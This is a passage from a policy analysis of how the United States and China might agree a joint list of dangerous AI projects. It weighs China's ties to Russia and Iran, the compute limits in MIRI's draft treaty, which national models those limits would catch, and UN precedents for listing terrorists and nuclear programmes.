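China has helped both Russia and Iran, but much of that help also served its own commercial interests, so an American negotiator may be wrong to assume that China would always shield them. The table draws on Adams, China Daily and Xinhua, except for the last entry on Iran, which reflects the lack of well-documented cases.

| Kind of support | Russia | Iran |
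|---|---|---|
| Trade | More than $185 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 28.4 per cent on a year earlier | China takes about 90 per cent of its oil sales |
| Military goods | Crucial dual-use parts for arms factories, but China probably tries to avoid sending lethal aid | Satellite images, dual-use goods and chemical ingredients from Chinese companies, but no full weapons systems |
| Formal commitment | Treaty against force and economic pressure, but no alliance | Strategic agreement without a defence clause |
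| AI | Research, training and a pilot project, with no chips promised | Little that is well documented |

China has done less for Russia and Iran than its statements of friendship might suggest. It voted for UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme between 2006 and 2010. In 2024 several Chinese banks delayed or refused payments from Russia after Washington threatened to punish foreign banks that helped Russia's arms industry. China did not fight for Iran during the 2026 war, and Adams reports that the lack of support for Tehran caused tension among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which he groups together as American adversaries. The U.S. Intelligence Community thinks the phrase "adversary alignment" overstates how closely the four cooperate.

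One explanation for this caution is that Beijing fears being dragged into a partner's crisis. Adams lists "conflict entanglement", harmful sanctions and damage to China's reputation as reasons for its care over defence ties with Iran. Powerful AI would increase the fear of entanglement, because a partner that believed its system could cripple American networks might take risks it would otherwise avoid. Beijing would then have to choose between rescuing the partner and watching it lose. On this argument, China has a reason to keep its partners' AI weak even if it never agrees to a list.

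The opposing argument is that China gains when its partners keep Washington busy. In July 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi had told the European Union's foreign policy chief that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. American officials think Chinese exports reduce Russia's incentive to agree to a ceasefire. Recorded Future found that a network linked to China had used the Iran war in anti-American propaganda. A Russian or Iranian AI project that tied down American spies and hackers could be useful to Beijing in the same way.

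The second argument fits Russia better than Iran. The war in Ukraine has drawn American attention to Europe while leaving China's trade with Russia largely intact, whereas the war with Iran closed a sea route that China needs. Under both arguments, Beijing would give a partner enough help to survive but too little to become unmanageable. China's AI agreements with Russia appear to largely fit this pattern.

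Beijing would probably let an Iranian AI project be stopped in return for sufficient concessions, because Washington wants such a project stopped far more than Beijing needs it to continue. China might ask for looser chip controls. It would promise not to supply Iran with chips much more readily than it would approve air strikes on an Iranian data centre, since it has condemned such attacks before and would not want to give Washington a precedent. A similar deal over Russia would be much riskier for Beijing, because Russia is a nuclear-armed neighbour that could respond by moving closer to the United States.

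## Ways to write a common target list

Washington and Beijing could start a target list with a deal in which Beijing lets Washington stop an Iranian project in return for some concession. They could also name projects one by one and give each other a veto, write a rule that applies to every country, or list only groups that are not governments. These methods would produce quite different lists from the same set of projects, mainly because only some of them let each power protect its partners.

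### Three imaginary projects

The threat formula, *a* + *h* × *c* + *l*, can show how the lists would differ. As before, *a* is accident risk, *h* is the owner's hostility, *c* is its ability to do harm and *l* is the rival's gain. All the numbers here are invented. A government wants a project on the list if it scores above 3.

| Project | *c* | Washington's *h* and *l* | Beijing's *h* and *l* | Scores if *a* = 1 (Washington, Beijing) | Scores if *a* = 4 (Washington, Beijing) |
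|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, an American partner | 5 | 0.1 and 1 | 0.4 and 2 | 2.5 and 5 | 5.5 and 8 |
| B, a Chinese partner | 3 | 0.8 and 1 | 0.1 and 0 | 4.4 and 1.3 | 7.4 and 4.3 |
| C, a criminal group | 3 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 3.4 and 3.4 | 6.4 and 6.4 |

When *a* is 1, Washington gives the American partner's project a score of 1 + 0.1 × 5 + 1 = 2.5, and Beijing gives it 1 + 0.4 × 5 + 2 = 5. Washington wants to stop the Chinese partner and the criminals, while Beijing wants to stop the American partner and the criminals, so only the criminals are on both lists.

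When *a* is 4, both governments want to stop all three projects. Any value above 2.7 would be enough, because Beijing's score for its own partner's project then passes 3. But Washington still ranks the Chinese partner's project first and the American partner's last, and Beijing does the reverse. With a limited number of inspectors, each would want to begin with the other's partner, and each might suspect that the other would lose interest once that project had stopped.

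They may also disagree about accident risk. Suppose Beijing puts *a* at 4 and Washington puts it at 1. Beijing would then agree to stop all three projects and Washington only two, so the common list would contain the criminals' project and the one run by China's partner. A government that admitted it feared accidents more than its rival could lose a partner's project and get nothing in return. Both governments therefore have a reason to understate their fear of accidents, even though it is the one fear that would help them agree.

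### Naming projects, with a veto for each power

Each government could propose names and strike off any name, so the list would contain only projects that both want to stop. Officials could add a particular laboratory based on intelligence about it, even if it was too small for any general rule to cover, and remove it from the list once its owner accepted inspections.

Among the countries discussed here, though, a double veto would probably protect nearly all of them. Washington would strike off Emirati, Israeli and Indian projects, because it has just signed a declaration with those countries to protect their AI infrastructure. Beijing would strike off Russian ones. An Iranian project might stay on the list if Washington offered Beijing enough. Proposing a name would also be risky. A government would have to show its rival the evidence, which might come from spies, and if the proposal leaked,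 the accused country would learn who had named it.

What goes on the list depends heavily on what happens when the two governments disagree. If a project went on the list unless both agreed to leave it off, all three imaginary projects would be on it even when *a* is 1. Neither power seems likely to accept that default for its partners.

### Trading one name for another

In a trade, Washington would give up the American partner's project and Beijing would give up the Chinese partner's. The distance of each score above or below 3 gives a rough measure of what each side gains or loses. When *a* is 1, Washington gains 1.4 from stopping the Chinese partner and loses 0.5 from stopping its own partner, for a net gain of 0.9. Beijing gains 2 and loses 1.7, for a net gain of only 0.3. Beijing would refuse the trade if it valued the benefits of its partner's project, which the formula leaves out,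 at more than 0.3.

Washington and Moscow made a similar trade in 1962. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States secretly promised to remove its own from Turkey. Neither power gave its partner a say, and Fidel Castro was furious, but they could carry out the trade because they controlled the warheads on those missiles. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that American companies run on American chips would be about as easy to trade. A model that a partner's own engineers had trained and copied would be much harder to trade, because the patron might be unable to keep its promise.

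Trading could also encourage the projects it was meant to stop. A power that expected to trade would have a reason to sponsor a project it didn't need, so that it had something to give up. After seeing the first trade, other partners might hide their work or look for a second patron.

### Listing only non-state actors

A list of criminal gangs and terrorist organisations would be the easiest to agree on and is the closest to what officials have proposed. Bessent's protocol was about non-state actors, and China's phrase about jointly preventing misuse could cover them too. Unofficial talks also offer some support for such a list. Hass and Edelman (2026), in *From Geneva*, draw on Edelman's seven years in one US–Chinese dialogue and discuss a shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. Official talks have not produced a list. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build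 Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the dialogue and incident channel agreed in September have no means of enforcement or verification. Officials could use them to exchange the names of dangerous groups, but neither side would have to act on the information.

A common target list of gangs would do little about superintelligence, because gangs do not train frontier models. They misuse, steal or download other people's, so listing them would mostly lead to arrests and closed accounts.

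Even "non-state" is open to argument. Mistral and Sarvam AI are private companies, so they are literally non-state actors. The Iranian hackers who used Gemini and ChatGPT raise the opposite problem. Washington would probably call them part of the Iranian state, but Tehran could deny any connection. If Beijing accepted the denial, it and Washington would be arguing about Iran again.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

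A general rule would let Washington and Beijing avoid arguing over names. The fullest design is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards superintelligence worldwide, including in the United States and China, possibly for decades. They describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

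Article IV limits training by the number of operations:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, members must ban it.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, an American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing, and developers may use only techniques from an approved list.
- Below 10²², developers need no permission.
- For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10²³.

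Article V requires any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Members have 120 days to find and move such clusters. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its maximum speed, could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴.

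Article III gives control to an executive council that initially has two members, the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. The head of that body can change the limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

Under Article X, any member country can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the council agrees, the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. The host and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the team, and no country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year. The United States and China also run their own verification efforts, with access to everything the technical body learns.

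The draft avoids judging intentions by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This in effect drops *h* and *l* from the formula, the two quantities on which Washington and Beijing disagree most, and uses compute as a stand-in for the rest.

But Washington and Beijing could still act on their disagreement through their vetoes. Both must approve any declared training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in a member country, and any inspection of a suspected secret site, so either can block them. A country would therefore need the support of both powers to carry out a declared training run in that range, but of only one to keep a secret site from being inspected. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states might join the council. Each would also have a veto, and Russia, for example, could use its veto to block inspections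 of its own laboratories.

### Whom the draft treaty would catch today

The ban would apply to new training, so countries could keep the models they had, but many could not train similar ones again. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies the six-operations rule of thumb to 13 open models and estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-8B took 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That model can run on a good laptop, and the treaty would ban another training run of that size. Most of the estimates below use the same rule.

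Switzerland would also be over the limit. *Apertus* (2025) puts the training of the country's public 70-billion-parameter model at 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 90 days on 4,096 chips. SK Telecom's model for the South Korean government's sovereign AI programme uses 33 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 8.2 trillion tokens, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six Emirati models from MBZUAI, at least two of which are over the limit.

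The Russian evidence is weaker. *GigaChat 3 Ultra*, a product listing on SourceForge, lists 36 billion parameters in use at a time and 14 trillion training tokens. According to *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*, Sber's newer model uses 28 billion parameters at a time. It would pass the limit if it was trained on about six trillion tokens.

India's largest home-built model, Sarvam 105B, falls just below the ban's threshold. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) reports that it uses about 10 billion parameters at a time, and daily.dev, which summarises developers' blogs, reports that it was trained on 12 trillion tokens.

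| Country | Model | Estimated training operations | A new run of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Apertus 70B | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon 32B | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Russia | GigaChat 3 Ultra | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon 375B | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| South Korea | A.X K2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Banned |
| United Arab Emirates | K2-Horizon 7B | 0.9 to 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Depends on the counting method |
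| India | Sarvam 105B | 0.7 × 10²⁴ | Needs American and Chinese approval |

This list is very different from the one either government would write. It includes a neutral European country and a treaty ally of the United States. It leaves out Iran, which has no prominent model of its own, because the limits don't stop anyone from running an existing model. The draft would deal with Iran mainly by controlling its access to chips. Members could have chips under monitoring, but a country that refused to join would normally get none.

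The Indian company Sarvam AI trained its models entirely in India with computing power from a government programme, according to its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. NVIDIA reports that Sarvam used more than 4,096 H100s, over 250 times the size of the largest cluster that could go unmonitored. Under the approval rule in Article IV, Sarvam's next model would need written permission from a Chinese official at the Indian data centre. India seems unlikely to accept that while its army faces China's in the Himalayas. Russia would presumably object to an American inspector for similar reasons.

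Large hosted data centres would need constant monitoring. If G42 received the 35,000 advanced chips that Washington approved and ran them at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours.

### How a neutral number can favour one side

Negotiators would know whose models were just above and below a compute limit, even if the limit didn't mention any country. Raising it to 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations would make South Korea's A.X K2 and the largest K2-Horizon model legal but leave Russia's GigaChat 3 Ultra over the limit. An American negotiator could find technical reasons to prefer that number, and a Chinese negotiator could find others for 3.5 × 10²⁴. At 10²⁵, the level at which the European Union's AI Act applies stricter rules, every model in the table would be legal.

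A very high ceiling on training compute would bind almost nobody except the two powers. Poleg, who charts Epoch AI's data up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute of frontier models. *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay from China Focus, sees this as an opportunity, because a rule about large training runs would involve only about two dozen organisations in the two countries. That is a good argument for an agreement between Washington and Beijing about their own companies, but it doesn't help much with third countries, which would start to matter as soon as the two leaders stopped.

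A low limit on training compute would most disadvantage countries that have not yet trained a large model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, uses a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's as the minimum for a model that could support schools, courts and public administration. Scher and colleagues put that run at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times their limit. Countries that trained such a model before the treaty could keep it, but Brazil would have to use one trained elsewhere.

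The limit would also need frequent changes, with reasons both to raise it and to lower it. Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold covers more and more models unless regulators raise it. Only 11 models had passed 10²³ operations in 2020, against 81 by 2024. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations would produce what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is a reason to lower the limit. They would ban much AI research to slow this fall. As long as the fall continued, the two powers would have to renegotiate the limit repeatedly, with a new set of countries near it each time.

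Rules based on what a model can do would target the danger more directly. The China Focus essay proposes testing models before release for three abilities: improving themselves without human approval, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and carrying out cyberattacks on their own. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict it before training. A test before release may come too late if the danger is that a system escapes during development. Officials would also have to decide how much assistance counts as helping to design a weapon, which the essay leaves to American and Chinese institutes.

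### Cut-off dates

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty uses a cutoff date to define nuclear-weapon states. Only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count, and five had done so. China qualified by just over two years, with a first test in October 1964. India, which first tested a device in 1974, missed the cutoff and has always refused to join the treaty, which it considers discriminatory. China also denounced the treaty for years, although the date favoured it, and joined only in 1992.

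The draft AI treaty implies a similar cutoff date. It treats any training of a model that existed before the agreement as further training, which members may continue up to 10²³ operations. American and Chinese companies could therefore keep systems far above the ceiling, while a country that was ready a month after the agreement could not build its first. Governments would have a strong reason to rush through one last large training run before negotiations ended, which is the kind of behaviour the treaty is supposed to prevent.

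Adapting a leader's model would not always avoid this. *Thomson* (2026) describes a sovereign model made by further training an existing one, using about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. That is far below the European Union's threshold but more than four times the draft treaty's limit for further training.

### Disputed evidence and negotiated exceptions

Even with a precise limit, somebody has to decide whether a project has crossed it, and estimates can vary widely even when developers publish their methods, as those of K2-Horizon and Thomson do. K2-Horizon's 7B model used about 9 × 10²³ operations counting only the main body of the network, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ including the parameters that convert words to numbers and back. Thomson's developers got a figure about 2.2 times higher for their larger model when they used measurements of how busy the chips were instead of a standard assumption. A disagreement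 that large could put the biggest K2-Horizon model on either side of the ceiling.

Checking a government that wants to deceive would be harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most verification methods need years of further research. Developers could also spread a secret training run over several smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could often make up for missing technology, but under the draft treaty each power can block challenge inspections.

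The United States and China have already had a dispute of this kind over missiles. In 1987, the United States, Canada, Japan and four European countries set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, which discourages exports of missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

In the early 1990s Washington twice imposed sanctions over Chinese transfers to Pakistan connected with the M-11 missile. China maintained that the M-11 was within the limits, since its stated range was just under 300 kilometres. But it carried well over 500 kilograms, and with a lighter warhead it could fly further. In 1994, after about three years of disagreement over how to read the limits, Beijing agreed that they covered any missile inherently able to carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres.

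Countries also design weapons to fall just under numerical limits. Russia and India originally gave their BrahMos cruise missile a range of 290 kilometres, just below the Missile Technology Control Regime's 300-kilometre threshold. If a common target list set a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations on training compute, many developers would probably keep their training runs just below it.

Governments also negotiate exceptions. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict nuclear exports, exempted India from its usual conditions at Washington's urging. China accepted the exemption and later supplied more reactors to its own partner, Pakistan, despite objections that the group's rules forbade it. In 2020 the United States decided to treat slower drones more leniently under the missile regime, which made it easier to offer armed drones to the Emirates.

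The draft AI treaty leaves room for similar bargains over which projects to exempt, rather than which to target. Article IV lets the technical body allow training above the ceiling for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety tests, unless Washington or Beijing objects. Washington could accept a Russian medical model if Beijing accepted an Emirati one.

### Why governments might accept a biased rule

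A rule can favour some countries and still be worth having for the others. The nuclear treaty divides its members into two classes, yet it has 191 parties. Most of them had no serious plan to build a bomb and wanted assurance that their neighbours would not build one either. The treaty also promised them access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. A government that expected to lose an AI race might accept an unequal rule for similar reasons, especially if it feared an accident in somebody else's laboratory.

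The nuclear treaty is also an encouraging precedent. Washington and Moscow negotiated much of it together during the Cold War, although it restricted partners of both. It mainly favoured countries that already had the bomb, so both rivals had reason to accept it. A compute ceiling would favour the United States and China in much the same way. They would find it easier to agree on a rule that kept both ahead of everyone else than on a list that helped one against the other.

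Third countries would probably want something in return. Scher and colleagues suggest security benefits and access to AI infrastructure, and under their draft, chip sales between members would be approved by default. That might satisfy a country that mainly wants good AI services. South Korea would be harder to persuade, because it is building its own models partly out of fear of losing access to American ones. It would want a promise that Washington could not easily withdraw.

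Even near-universal acceptance might not be enough. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. People still generally consider the treaty a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues set a much stricter standard for AI because they consider a single superintelligence built outside the agreement about as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, one determined country that refused a rule it thought unfair could make the agreement fail.

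## What joint lists of terrorists and nuclear programmes show

Washington and Beijing have spent decades deciding which terrorists and nuclear programmes the United Nations should punish, though they have never drawn up a common list of dangerous AI projects. Both can veto Security Council resolutions as permanent members, so each has had much the same power to block a name as it would have with a common AI list. They have agreed most easily on groups that neither wanted to protect. When a case involved a partner of either country, they usually agreed late, and changes in their wider relationship later undid much of what they had agreed.

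### How the Security Council lists a terrorist

In October 1999 the Council created its 1267 committee, named after the resolution that founded it, to run sanctions against the Taliban. The committee now deals with al-Qaida, Islamic State and anyone associated with them. Every country must freeze the assets of the people and groups on its list, keep the people out and refuse to sell them arms. All 15 members of the Council sit on the committee, which decides by consensus. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out the steps:

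1. A UN member proposes a name, with evidence of a link to al-Qaida or Islamic State. Nobody needs to have convicted the person of a crime.
2. Committee members have ten working days to object. If none does, the name goes on the list.
3. A member that wants more time can place a *hold*, giving its reasons. The name is then pending, and other members can add holds of their own.
4. A hold normally lasts up to six months, and the committee can extend it by up to three more in extraordinary circumstances. After that the name goes on the list unless a member objects.

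One objection is enough to keep a name off the list. The country that proposed the name can still take it to the full Council, where it needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member. A government can delay a name for about nine months, but must then object or give way, because silence counts as consent. The committee normally meets behind closed doors, so a government that delays faces little public criticism.

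The list names roughly 250 people and just under 90 organisations. Al-Qaida and Islamic State have no patron among the permanent members, so most entries were probably easy to agree on. The three cases below are less typical, but they are better guides to third-party AI projects because China or the United States had a particular interest in each.

### The East Turkestan Islamic Movement

The East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM) is a Uyghur group that wanted an independent state in Xinjiang, in western China. In December 2001 the State Department's head of counter-terrorism said in Beijing that Washington did not consider Xinjiang's separatists part of the global terrorist network. But on 26 August 2002 Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage announced that the United States was adding ETIM to its list of terrorist groups. OFAC, the office that runs American financial sanctions, recorded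 the step on 3 September in its *SDGT Designation* (2002), and the UN committee added ETIM to its own list on 11 September.

Accounts differ on who proposed listing the group. The US Treasury's *Press Statement on the UN Designation of The Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* credits Afghanistan, Kyrgyzstan, the United States and China, while UN News' *Security Council adds 2 names to list of Al-Qaida and Taliban operatives* mentions only China. China may have submitted the name with the others' support. Either way, Washington was willing to take public responsibility for the proposal.

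Washington had its own reason to do so. According to *Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement*, the UN Security Council committee's summary of the case, there was evidence that members of the group had taken steps to plan attacks on American interests, including the embassy in Kyrgyzstan. But the United States also wanted China's cooperation over Iraq that autumn, and China had published new controls on missile exports the day before Armitage spoke. The timing suggests a trade, though the embassy plot alone might have been reason enough. American officials tried to limit the concession by saying, according to VOA, that the decision did not endorse a general Chinese crackdown on the Uyghurs.

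The two governments still agreed in 2009, when the committee listed ETIM's leader, Abdul Haq, and the US Treasury also sanctioned him. By 2020 Washington was accusing Beijing of mass repression in Xinjiang. That November it published an order removing ETIM from the Terrorist Exclusion List, which is used in immigration cases (Radio Free Asia's *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China’s Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown*). Washington said it did this because there was "no credible evidence" that the group still existed, and Beijing condemned the decision, according to DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020).

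ETIM is still on the UN list. Removing a name normally takes consensus as well, so Washington could change its own list but could not change the joint one alone. Under the same rule, a laboratory could stay on a joint list of AI projects long after one of the two powers had changed its mind. Each would therefore have good reason to be cautious about the first entries it accepted.

### Masood Azhar

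Masood Azhar founded Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group based in Pakistan that has attacked India many times. The committee listed the group in October 2001. India first asked the committee to list Azhar himself in 2009, but China, Pakistan's closest partner, blocked the request. India tried again in 2016 after an attack on its air base at Pathankot. China used the full nine months, placing a hold at the end of March, extending it in the autumn and objecting at the end of December. China also blocked a proposal by the United States, Britain and France to list him in 2017.

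On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed responsibility. The three Western members proposed listing Azhar again within two weeks, and China placed another hold in March. Washington then circulated a draft resolution for the full Council to sanction Azhar. China could have vetoed it, but would have had to do so in an open meeting and defend its vote there.

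Beijing dropped its hold on 1 May 2019, saying that the sponsors had revised their material. The committee's published reasons for the listing do not mention Pulwama or Kashmir, which let Pakistan present it as a decision about one man rather than a judgment on its dispute with India. China's change of position therefore seems to have depended on both the prospect of public embarrassment and wording that was less damaging to Pakistan.

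Ten years of pressure had produced agreement on listing Azhar, but the concession did not extend to his associates. Rediff's *China, Pakistan Seek UN Terror Tag for Baloch Militant Group* (2025) reports that China objected to listing his brother in 2023. In 2025 China delayed Indian proposals against five members of Jaish-e-Mohammed and another group, Lashkar-e-Taiba, and blocked action against The Resistance Front, which is linked to Lashkar-e-Taiba.

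Even when countries agree to list a group, listing is a weak way to police it. Jaish-e-Mohammed had been on the list for more than 17 years when it claimed the Pulwama bombing. The committee relies on each country to enforce the sanctions, including the country where the group is based.

### The Balochistan Liberation Army

Beijing and Washington swapped roles over the Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA), which seeks independence for Balochistan, a Pakistani province where China has invested heavily. The group and its suicide unit, the Majeed Brigade, have killed Chinese citizens. Washington put the BLA under financial sanctions in 2019. In August 2025 it added the group to its better-known list of foreign terrorist organisations, while US relations with Pakistan were improving, according to Bloomberg's *US Names Outlawed Pakistani Group as Terrorist Organization* (2025).

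When Pakistan and China asked the committee to list the BLA in September 2025, every Council member had recently condemned the group's violence. The UN Security Council's *Security Council Press Statement on Terrorist Attack in Pakistan* (2025) called a March attack on a passenger train heinous and cowardly, and noted that the BLA had claimed it.

The United States, Britain and France placed a hold anyway. Firstpost reported that they found too little evidence linking the BLA to al-Qaida or Islamic State. Outlook India, citing the news agency PTI, reported that the same three countries blocked the proposal in June 2026, about nine months after Pakistan and China submitted it. Nine months is normally the longest a hold can last.

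Their objection was that the committee deals only with al-Qaida, Islamic State and their affiliates, so a local militant group does not qualify however violent it is. This is a fair reading of the committee's rules, and the BLA is an ethnic nationalist movement rather than a jihadist one. The Express Tribune's *UNSC blacklisting of BLA key to sustained regional security, counterterrorism cooperation* (2026) nevertheless treats the objection as a technicality. Washington may also not have wanted to take sides between Pakistan and India, which denies Pakistan's accusation that it supports Baloch militants. There is no public evidence that this influenced Washington's decision.

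The legal argument weakened in August. UN monitors passed on reports from governments in the region that the BLA shared supply networks with Islamic State's Afghan branch and that al-Qaida had trained BLA fighters, according to The Express Tribune's *UN report flags BLA’s tactical collaboration with Afghan-based groups* (2026). Those governments may well include Pakistan, which has an interest in the finding. China tried again to have the BLA sanctioned on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Its acting ambassador, Sun Lei, urged members to set aside "political considerations", according to The Express Tribune's *China renews UNSC push to sanction BLA, Majeed Brigade* (2026). He also asked the committee to rely on solid evidence and broad consensus. Chinese officials had used very similar language to defend their holds on Azhar.

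Washington and Beijing both call the BLA a terrorist group but still cannot put it on a joint list, because they disagree about what the list is for. An AI list could easily run into the same problem. If it covered only projects that aimed at superintelligence, for example, either government could protect a dangerous cyberweapons laboratory by arguing that it was outside the list's scope. These three cases also suggest that non-state groups, often thought to be the easiest place to start, may not be easy to agree on when they are active in a dispute involving either government's partner.

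### Five nuclear programmes

Nuclear programmes are more like state-backed AI projects than terrorist groups are, because the target is usually a government with a patron. Among countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise as nuclear powers, the table covers the five whose programmes have caused the longest arguments.

| Country | When Washington and Beijing agreed | What they did together | What ended or limited it |
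|---|---|---|---|
| India | June 1998 | Voted to condemn its nuclear tests, without sanctions | Washington lifted its own sanctions in 2001 and won India an exemption from export rules in 2008 |
| Pakistan | June 1998 | Voted for the same resolution | Washington lifted its own sanctions in 2001, and China kept building reactors there |
| North Korea | 2006 to 2017 | Voted for ten rounds of sanctions | China and Russia vetoed new sanctions in 2022, and Russia ended the expert panel in 2024 |
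| Iran | 2006 to 2010, and 2015 | Voted for four rounds of sanctions, then for a deal that lifted them | Washington left the deal in 2018, and the two dispute whether sanctions returned in 2025 |
| Israel | June 1981 only | Voted to ask it to accept inspections, without sanctions | Washington protects Israel, which is not a member of the treaty |

### India and Pakistan

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan followed on 28 and 30 May. On 6 June the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests, told both countries to stop developing nuclear weapons and encouraged other countries not to export anything that could help their weapons programmes. Three weeks later, in Beijing, Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin issued a joint statement on South Asia that repeated much of this.

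Agreement was quick partly because it required little of the countries that agreed. The resolution imposed no sanctions, and neither India nor Pakistan was likely to give up weapons it had just tested. The United States had its own sanctions on both, but lifted most of them in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and wanted closer relations with India.

After the Security Council demanded in Resolution 1172 that India and Pakistan stop their nuclear weapons programmes, Washington and Beijing each made an exception for its own partner. Washington secured a 2008 exemption that let India import nuclear fuel, and China supplied Pakistan with five reactors that began operating between 2011 and 2022. Neither step clearly broke the resolution, since the reactors were civilian and under inspection. But importing fuel lets a country save its own uranium for weapons, and the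 Council's demand now has no practical effect.

The United States had made this kind of bargain with Pakistan before. It opposed Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1970s, but after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan it needed Pakistan as a route for supplying fighters there. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Hal Brands quotes President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, on the American objection: "we will now set that aside for the time being". Pakistan finished its weapon while it was a partner of both the United States and China.

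### North Korea

China's votes against North Korea are the best evidence that a patron will help to punish its own partner. North Korea is the only country China has a mutual defence treaty with. Even so, after North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, China voted for Security Council Resolution 1718, which banned sales of heavy weapons and nuclear technology. By December 2017, the Council had adopted nine more sanctions resolutions, all unanimously. The last limited refined oil deliveries to 500,000 barrels a year and required governments to send North Korean workers home within two years.

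China wanted to restrain North Korea without making its government collapse, so it usually accepted new sanctions after a test but worked to soften them. It also had an interest in agreeing because the tests took place close to its border and gave the United States a reason to put more missile defences in South Korea. Washington had also shown that it would punish Chinese banks and traders on its own if the Security Council did nothing.

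The agreement broke down as relations among the great powers worsened. On 26 May 2022 China and Russia vetoed a US resolution to tighten limits on oil after a series of North Korean missile launches. The other thirteen members voted for it. This was the Council's first public split over sanctions on North Korea since 2006. On 28 March 2024 Russia, which was by then using North Korean shells in Ukraine, vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, and a group of governments later set up a replacement outside the UN.

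The sanctions are still in force, because lifting them would need a new resolution that Washington could veto. The North Korea list has therefore also outlasted the agreement behind it, but with less monitoring and little pressure on those who ignore it. Even 11 years of agreement between Washington and Beijing did not stop the programme, and North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests after the first sanctions.

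### Iran

Iran's case began with a dispute over inspections. Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002, and UN inspectors later found that the country had broken its reporting obligations. In February 2006 the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted, with China's support, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the plant became public.

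China bought a great deal of Iranian oil, but it voted for all four rounds of UN Security Council sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. It could accept them partly because they did not restrict most of that trade. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its uranium enrichment in return for the lifting of sanctions. The Council unanimously endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231.

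The negotiators knew that China or Russia might later veto new sanctions, so they reversed the usual rule. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was seriously breaking it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. This arrangement, known as *snapback*, is a real example of the default described earlier, in which a project is on the list unless both powers agree to leave it off. China accepted it, but in a case where it was glad to see the sanctions lifted.

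The United States left the deal in May 2018. It tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, but almost all the other Council members replied that it had given up the right to do so. Britain, France and Germany, which were still in the deal, triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members, including China and Russia, voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. A Chinese and Russian proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

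China, Russia and Iran consider the return of UN sanctions on Iran invalid, arguing that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions expired on 18 October 2025. Washington believes that Chinese companies must obey the old sanctions, which Beijing believes no longer exist. Snapback bypassed the veto but could not make China enforce the sanctions.

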